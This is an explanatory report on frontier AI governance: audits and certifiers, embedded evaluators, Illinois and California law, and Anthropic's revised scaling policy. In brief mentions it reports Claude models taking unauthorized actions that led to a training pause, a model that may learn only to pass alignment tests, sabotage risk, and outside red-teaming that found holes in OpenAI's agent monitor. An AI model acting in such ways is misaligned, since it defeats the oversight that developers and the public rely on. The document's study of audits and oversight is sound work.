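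AI developers have some of the same reasons as nuclear utilities to care about one another's safety, since one company's accident could bring strict rules for everyone. But most US electric utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so a manager from Ohio could tour a plant in Pennsylvania without learning anything that would win customers from it. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see what Anthropic most wants to hide from OpenAI. Frontier developers also have no mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's, and no federal agency licenses them as the NRC licenses reactors.

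### A certified breast implant

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. For years, it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared, and it held a valid certificate the whole time.

EU law required an outside check before a company could sell such implants. Private firms approved by national governments did the checking, but manufacturers chose and paid them. PIP used the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which examined the design documents and inspected the company's quality management system. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. TÜV did not test the implants or look at the company's purchase records, which could have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

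French health officials uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but had to act if it saw evidence that a product might not comply. A French appeals court nevertheless held TÜV liable to some of the women in 2021. EU law now requires unannounced inspections of such manufacturers at least once every five years.

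Most of the safeguards were in place, including a standard, an auditor, a government that approved the auditor, and the possibility that PIP would lose its right to sell. The audit failed because it depended on the company being honest. It could have found careless mistakes but was poorly suited to finding deliberate fraud. TÜV also had little commercial reason to look harder than the rules required, since PIP paid for the audits.

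### What an ISO certificate covers

AI companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard published in December 2023. A company decides which of its activities the certificate will cover. It then adopts an AI policy, assesses risks and possible effects on people, chooses controls from a list of 38, explains why it left any out, and regularly reviews how well these measures work. An auditor reads the documents, then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check every year. National accreditation bodies can approve the certifiers, and since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what certifiers must know about AI.

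The auditor does not test what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The standard contains no limit on dangerous abilities, and each company decides how much risk it will accept. If a company's procedure requires a manager to sign a risk assessment before every release, the auditor can confirm that the manager signed. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, which is decent evidence that it has an organized process for managing AI, but not that any particular Claude model is safe.

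### Auditing a developer against its own framework

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an outside reviewer check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep risks low enough if the developer followed it perfectly. A company with a limit as loose as the one xAI set on dishonesty in 2025 could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

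For each design choice, the paper offers three levels of ambition.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also evidence from daily operations and technical systems |
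| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company has broken its framework | No delay to any of its plans | Some delays until it complies in a few key areas | Some delays until it complies in key areas |

A minimalist review would be hard to distinguish from symbolic compliance. The reviewer would read about the company's intentions, the public would learn only that a review had happened, and the company could release its next model on schedule whatever the reviewer found. But even a modest review may help the company internally. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to work better when they expect an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers.

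Deeper reviews carry more risk because the reviewer learns information that thieves or competitors would want. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that involved outside firms. Attackers also target evaluators. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

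Readers of an audit also need to know how thorough it was. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. TÜV would have needed something close to this fourth level to catch PIP. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels aren't yet feasible for AI.

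Brundage and colleagues also want a program to accredit auditors and a board, modeled on the one for accounting firms, with power to revoke accreditation. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, they suggest standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. Audit conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed, since a company may update its model within days. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but the proposals would also expose those organizations to more scrutiny.

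A harder problem is that auditors may have no good standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An accountant can check a sale against a bank statement, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an advanced model would try to escape human control. A model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass the test. An auditor can therefore confirm that a developer followed its procedure for this risk, but can't yet say with much confidence that the procedure works.

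### Evaluators inside the companies

In the fall of 2026, two leading developers gave outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

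The terms of an outside review matter as much as the reviewers' access. Until recently, Anthropic could stop METR from publishing a review. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto the new team's conclusions.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| A METR review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on earlier terms | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
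| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Anthropic can redact confidential information but can't veto the report |
| OpenAI's four assessors | What each agreement covers | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer must publish the report but can redact it for reasons such as trade secrets and security |

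*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that, under the earlier terms, Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change any conclusions before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that, under stronger terms, the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The later evaluators had seen extensive internal data, while the earlier reviewers had read only one report, so there was much more confidential information to redact.

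Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. They know this because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers could mistake a heavily redacted assessment for a complete one.

The access still produced new information. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under two and a higher figure described as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July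 models was low. But it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which the public report gave readers little reason to suspect.

Outside reviewers have also found faults in safeguards. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found several new vulnerabilities. A similar METR exercise at Anthropic in March had also found vulnerabilities, and such findings are better evidence of a serious review than a clean report is.

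Critics doubt that these evaluators are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can take back whatever authority it has given METR. METR has disclosed the social ties. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports. That answers part of the criticism, but METR still has no power to delay a release.

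A more familiar problem is that companies pay their own evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture, already the largest user of its coding tool, to evaluate its models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. PIP also chose and paid its certifier, TÜV, but TÜV was not one of PIP's biggest customers. Anthropic has written that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, and that pooled or government funding would be better than paying them directly, but neither kind of funding exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

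### What Illinois will require

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. The audits are annual and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that qualifies shortly before the 2028 start date, or after it, has 90 days to hire an auditor. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state's law otherwise generally follows those of California and New York. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, concludes that California also needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI developers.

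The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, and must describe any material deviations. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power to carry it out. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough. A developer can therefore make a good result more likely by promising less, although it must publish a justification for any material change to the framework.

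Several important points are still open, and developers have to guess at them while they prepare:

- **Who can be an auditor.** The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The law doesn't create a body to approve auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few firms may qualify at first, since financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and AI researchers may never have done a formal audit.
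- **Which standards apply.** Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". For company accounts, that phrase refers to an established body of rules. There is no such body of rules for AI safety.
- **What counts as a conflict.** Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the law doesn't define the term. It plainly covers shares. Whether it covers a large customer such as Accenture is much less clear. Friendships between auditors and the developer's staff, which worry Gyges, don't disqualify anyone, but the auditor has to report conflicts of interest.
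- **When the first report is due.** The duty to follow a framework under Illinois law begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor. The law sets no date for finishing the audit and doesn't specify what period the first one should cover.

Latham & Watkins advises developers to start looking for auditors now, decide how to protect secrets during an audit, and document who is responsible for what. Signing a long contract with one firm is riskier than these steps, because Illinois could later take a stricter view of an auditor's competence or independence. The auditors that developers are hiring under the Joint Commitment may not meet the Illinois requirements.

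The weakest part of the Illinois system is its consequences for developers. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The largest fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just falls under the law. A bad audit doesn't block a release. Developers may worry more about the publicity, because they must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. They must also describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

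If Illinois officials eventually decide that a federal law or guidance document is at least roughly as strict as the state's own rules, a developer can declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and the state will treat it as complying. This resembles deemed status, but the developer follows a federal requirement instead of getting a private accreditor's approval. The federal rule must require comparable independent audits, so a developer preparing for an audit will probably still need one even if Illinois accepts a federal substitute.

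## How Anthropic revised a policy written in expectation of regulation

Illinois's auditors will check whether developers followed their own frameworks, but developers can rewrite those frameworks. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since publishing it in September 2023. In the largest revision, in February 2026, it withdrew a commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by the time the commitment became too demanding for one company, but they mostly weren't.

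### The original plan

Anthropic loosely modeled the policy on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, was a set of safeguards for models with certain abilities. Anthropic (2023) classified its models as ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It described the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in some detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined, but promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any model that reached ASL-3.

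In a review of the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described four ways it had hoped the policy would work:

1. Staff would build safeguards faster if the company couldn't train or launch a new model without them.
2. Other companies would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or shape new laws.
3. When a model reached a dangerous level of ability, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too.
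4. Governments would help with later safeguards that one company probably couldn't provide alone, such as preventing hostile states from misusing a model.

Anthropic had committed to safeguards that it might not be able to deliver without governments, so the plan depended on governments acting before its models became too capable.

### The threshold for biological weapons

The policy relied on if-then commitments: if a model could do something dangerous, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the commitment on biological weapons worked roughly like this:

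1. Anthropic would test a model thoroughly if it was notably more capable than the last one it had tested this way, or if six months of improvements had built up.
2. The tests would assess whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it.
3. Unless Anthropic could show that the model was far enough below this threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.
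4. The model would then need the ASL-3 safeguards. These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from thieves who weren't working for a state.
5. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would quickly reduce the risk to an acceptable level in some other way until they were.

The rule about uncertain results became important when Anthropic's models began to pass most of its quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

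In May 2025, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, although it was uncertain whether they were required. It could do so because the safeguards were feasible and their cost was reasonable. They included classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. At ASL-4, the same uncertainty might have forced the company to stop development for a long time.

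### Anthropic's assessment in 2026

Anthropic concluded that the policy had strengthened its safeguards, because the company had improved its classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard. This is plausible, although outsiders can't tell what Anthropic would have built without the policy. The company also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had soon adopted broadly similar frameworks, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU had started to require them. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's influence, although the UK government was also encouraging such policies.

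Other parts of the plan had failed. Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, this would be evidence for industry-wide action. Instead, Anthropic could often say only that it could not rule out a danger, which is a weak argument for asking competitors to slow down. Governments acted slowly, and US federal policy shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth.

Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by the research organization RAND. RAND described its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

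Each problem made the others harder to solve. Anthropic had trouble persuading governments to act without clear evidence of danger, and it couldn't provide the strongest safeguards without government help. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

### What replaced the commitment to pause

The company's wording on pausing has become much weaker.

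| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic commits to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it can't comply with the safety procedures |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The policy is a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even where it has made no commitment to delay |

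In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Any company can do that without a policy. Version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. For the industry, it recommends safeguards that even well-funded attackers with skilled staff would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund point out that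 Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards, only its commitments to stronger ones later.

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of those commitments. It lists public goals and Anthropic's own assessment of its progress. One goal was to build an internal method for bypassing its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The result is specific and useful, but Anthropic both chose the goal and decided whether it had met it.

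Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review. METR has already reviewed parts of these reports, though mostly by Anthropic's choice.

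A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not count as doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that steady progress might continue without accelerating, and acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

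That argument is reasonable, but the timing is awkward because METR thought Anthropic's models from the same month might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the February revision, has argued that rigid commitments distorted the company's planning. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund explain that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk.

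Critics think Anthropic withdrew a promise just as it began to constrain the company. The history gives them some support:

- In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance. Two months later, it applied ASL-3 for the first time.
- In May 2025, the same month it applied ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders.
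- On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it removed that threshold and kept a higher one.

Anthropic had a reason for each change. For example, it thought people were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its safeguards than by stealing its weights, so insider threats mattered less for ASL-3. It also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work, although the model had not crossed the threshold that would have required a similar analysis. But a company often learns how hard a commitment will be to meet only when it is about to apply it, so both sensible corrections and convenient retreats can come at that point.

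Karnofsky has described Anthropic's old commitments to pause on its own as "implied", but the 2023 text was stronger. Anthropic called its main ASL-3 commitments "difficult, binding constraints". Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the UK government, said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part. Readers had good reason to take this as a promise, even though Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

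Williams and Freund initially reacted rather negatively to the revision, then became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and fall behind if it had to pause, keep it and then use an exception to avoid pausing, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the third, which Anthropic chose. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they already doubted it would pause. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding reports like Anthropic's.

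Their proposals show that Anthropic could have promised more without promising to pause. It could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. A bad Risk Report or a missed goal can embarrass the company, but neither automatically stops a release.

Breaches of the new policy may also be harder to find. In 2024, under the old policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. The new policy still has deadlines for Risk Reports, but most of its goals can change. Its recommendations for the industry require a "strong argument" for safety instead of a specific list of safeguards, and people can easily disagree about whether an argument is strong.

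### Commitments that depend on competitors

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that another company's model posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" to pose one. Since then, Anthropic has given competitors' conduct much more weight in its policy, and other developers have added clauses about competitors' conduct to theirs.

| Policy | How competitors' conduct affects safeguards |
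|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | The company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It promises its strictest approach only if it is clearly ahead, or if every competitor with a similar model is also careful |
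| OpenAI, 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without them |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them |

Under its clause in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can lower its safeguards only if it confirms what the competitor has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and remains more protective than the competitor. OpenAI thus starts with stronger safeguards that it can lower under set conditions, while Anthropic now starts with weaker commitments and needs a reason to strengthen them.

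Anthropic's current commitments to delay leave a large gap. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors reach this level within a few weeks of one another, and one competitor is careless. Neither commitment would apply, because Anthropic wouldn't be clearly ahead and not every competitor would be careful.

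A close race is probably the most important case, because it gives everyone a reason to cut corners, and it may also be the most common. Amodei has said that US frontier developers "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic would also need strong evidence about competitors' safeguards and unreleased models, and it admits it often won't have that evidence.

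Anthropic defends these conditions by arguing that if it paused alone, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a real collective action problem, but every developer can make the same argument, and none has to become more careful first if each is waiting for the others.

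### Delays that no commitment required

Anthropic has slowed down several times since it dropped the commitment. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused some higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks after three incidents. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text.) Lotz reported that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

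Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the decision more broadly as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

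This delay is roughly what the 2023 commitment was supposed to achieve, so Anthropic can evidently slow down without such a commitment. The staff transfers are particularly good evidence because they take people away from building the next model. But outsiders don't know the original training schedule, and investors apparently didn't expect the delay to cost the company much, since its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Competitors also can't rely on a voluntary delay as much as on a commitment, because Anthropic can end it at any time.

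Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, about four to six times as long. The policy has a similar gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still defends a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in it. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, which also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best company's safeguards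 are inadequate, because competitors copy the speed as well as the safeguards.

Williams and Freund had argued that if the main problem was collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's essay does this by proposing a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving their successors, and measures to control the pace of the frontier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development.

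### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A limit on every leading developer would avoid the problem of one company pausing alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

On November 30, the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Their proposal resembles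 Anthropic's original if-then commitments, except that every developer would face the same limit.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected using the measure to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

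Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons describes the danger directly, but nobody could say with confidence when a model had crossed it. Developers could agree much more easily on whether a model had passed a perplexity limit, but that wouldn't show whether the model could help someone make a weapon. They would still need to test for particular dangers and agree on which safeguards were adequate. Competitors who agreed to limit their progress could also face the same antitrust objections as the companies sued in September.

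## How company practice becomes law and what the law then changes

When lawmakers regulate frontier AI, they often start from what the leading developers already do. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a similar pattern in US civil rights law, which she called legal endogeneity, where regulated organizations devise practices that courts and lawmakers then adopt as the meaning of the law. The law can spread a practice that works to companies that would never have adopted it, but if the practice only looks good, the law ends up protecting companies that use it.

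### How employers' procedures became evidence in court

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Edelman's theory, which Edelman (2016) set out at length in the book *Working Law*, has roughly four steps:

1. Employers created structures such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures to signal that they took the law seriously.
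2. Other employers copied them, whether or not they reduced discrimination.
3. Employers' lawyers presented these structures in court as evidence of fair treatment.
4. Judges began to accept the evidence, often without asking whether the structures worked, which gave employers more reason to keep them.

None of the civil rights statutes explicitly required these structures. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues) showed that judges increasingly relied on them anyway. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) then used the same data to examine who won. Trained law students recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of structure in a sample of 1,024 federal district and appeals court opinions from 1965 to 1999. A judge "deferred" to a structure by using it as evidence that there was no discrimination without checking that it was adequate, or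 despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

In a 2000 case, an employee said her immediate supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor and didn't promise to protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged that the policy was flawed but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

District judges deferred to at least one structure in 20–30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Each structure that a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. For an employee with the average 43% chance, that means a chance of about 20%. The drop was almost as large as when a judge had examined a structure and found it adequate.

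Judges may sometimes have decided for the employer first and mentioned the structure afterward to justify the decision. Krieger and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt that it explains the whole pattern. The association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favored employees more, and it held when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge. The study can't show how many of these decisions were wrong, because nobody knows which employers had discriminated.

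Some of the structures did work. Krieger and colleagues cite research that found employers held accountable for specific goals and timetables hired and promoted more women and minorities into management, while diversity training did little. A practice that companies devised can therefore make a good legal requirement, but officials have to check its results.

### From frameworks to statutes

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. This was much more than most developers were doing. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

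SB 53's main requirement came from company practice. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, legislators found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. They also found that not all developers reported enough to protect the public, so they made frameworks compulsory for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

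California's SB 53 closely follows company practice on thresholds. In 2023, Anthropic sorted models into levels by their dangerous abilities and matched each level with safeguards. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and how it chooses safeguards based on the results. The legislators didn't adopt Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. A developer must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, but SB 53 doesn't require it to hold the model back. The law therefore didn't prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise in February 2026.

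The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, and Ziosi and colleagues credit it with inspiring laws in New York and Illinois. But New York's legislators had passed their own bill, the RAISE Act, a few months before California's passed SB 53. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53, removing the ban and cutting the largest fine to $3 million.

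The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the Act gives little detail on how. Independent experts supplied the details in the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Three months earlier, Lily Stelling and other researchers had compared a late draft of the code's safety and security measures with documents from more than a dozen companies. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. They did not treat these passages as proof of legal compliance, since a company can describe a practice without following it. Still, the experts were asking for many things that several developers already said they did.

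This probably made the code easier to sign. By August 2025, the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the AI Act.

### What the laws add

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
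| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

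SB 53 mainly changes what happens when a company doesn't keep its commitments. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the state attorney general can sue those that don't. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

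Some of these duties go beyond what most companies did voluntarily. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public can't see these summaries, but officials can use them to learn about a dangerous model before the company releases it, or even if the company never releases it.

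SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it can't use a contract to stop them. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to, say, their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also set up an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. These protections could matter a great deal because employees are often the only people who know that a company has skipped a test. But an engineer who trains models without any responsibility for safety may not qualify, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

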